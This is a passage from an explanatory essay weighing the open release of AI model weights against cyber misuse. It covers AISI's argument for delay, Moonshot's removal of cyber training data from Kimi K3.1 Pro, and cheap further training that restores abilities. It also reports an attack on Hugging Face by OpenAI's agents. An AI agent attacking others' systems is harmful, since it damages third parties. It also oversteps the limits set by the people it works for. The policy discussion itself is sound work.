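Supporters of open release argue that defenders need the same tools as attackers. A hospital or government office can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential data to another company, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model later. Moonshot adds that more organisations could check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models while fighting off the attack by OpenAI's agents.

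Opponents answer that attackers need only one working copy. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the filters or take it offline, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to discover, because the developer has no records of what a model does on a criminal's own computer.

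Whether these models help attackers or defenders more depends partly on how quickly defenders can act. Finding a flaw helps defenders only once someone has written and installed a fix, whereas an attacker can use the flaw immediately. AISI sees the gap between open-weight and closed models as time for defenders to use the better closed models to fix problems first. This is a good argument for delaying the release of the most capable open-weight models, but it works only if defenders can get access to the closed ones, so strict vetting of those who want access weakens the case against open release.

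GLM 5.3's Firefox exploits showed that a model can be dangerous without being the best. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind the best models, one would match GPT-6 Astra between about January and April 2027.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said in October that it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This may reduce the model's skill at specialised attacks, but Luo and colleagues found that models with better general abilities also broke into more servers. Others can also train a downloaded model further. Normann and colleagues spent only $121 doing this for their small Linux model.
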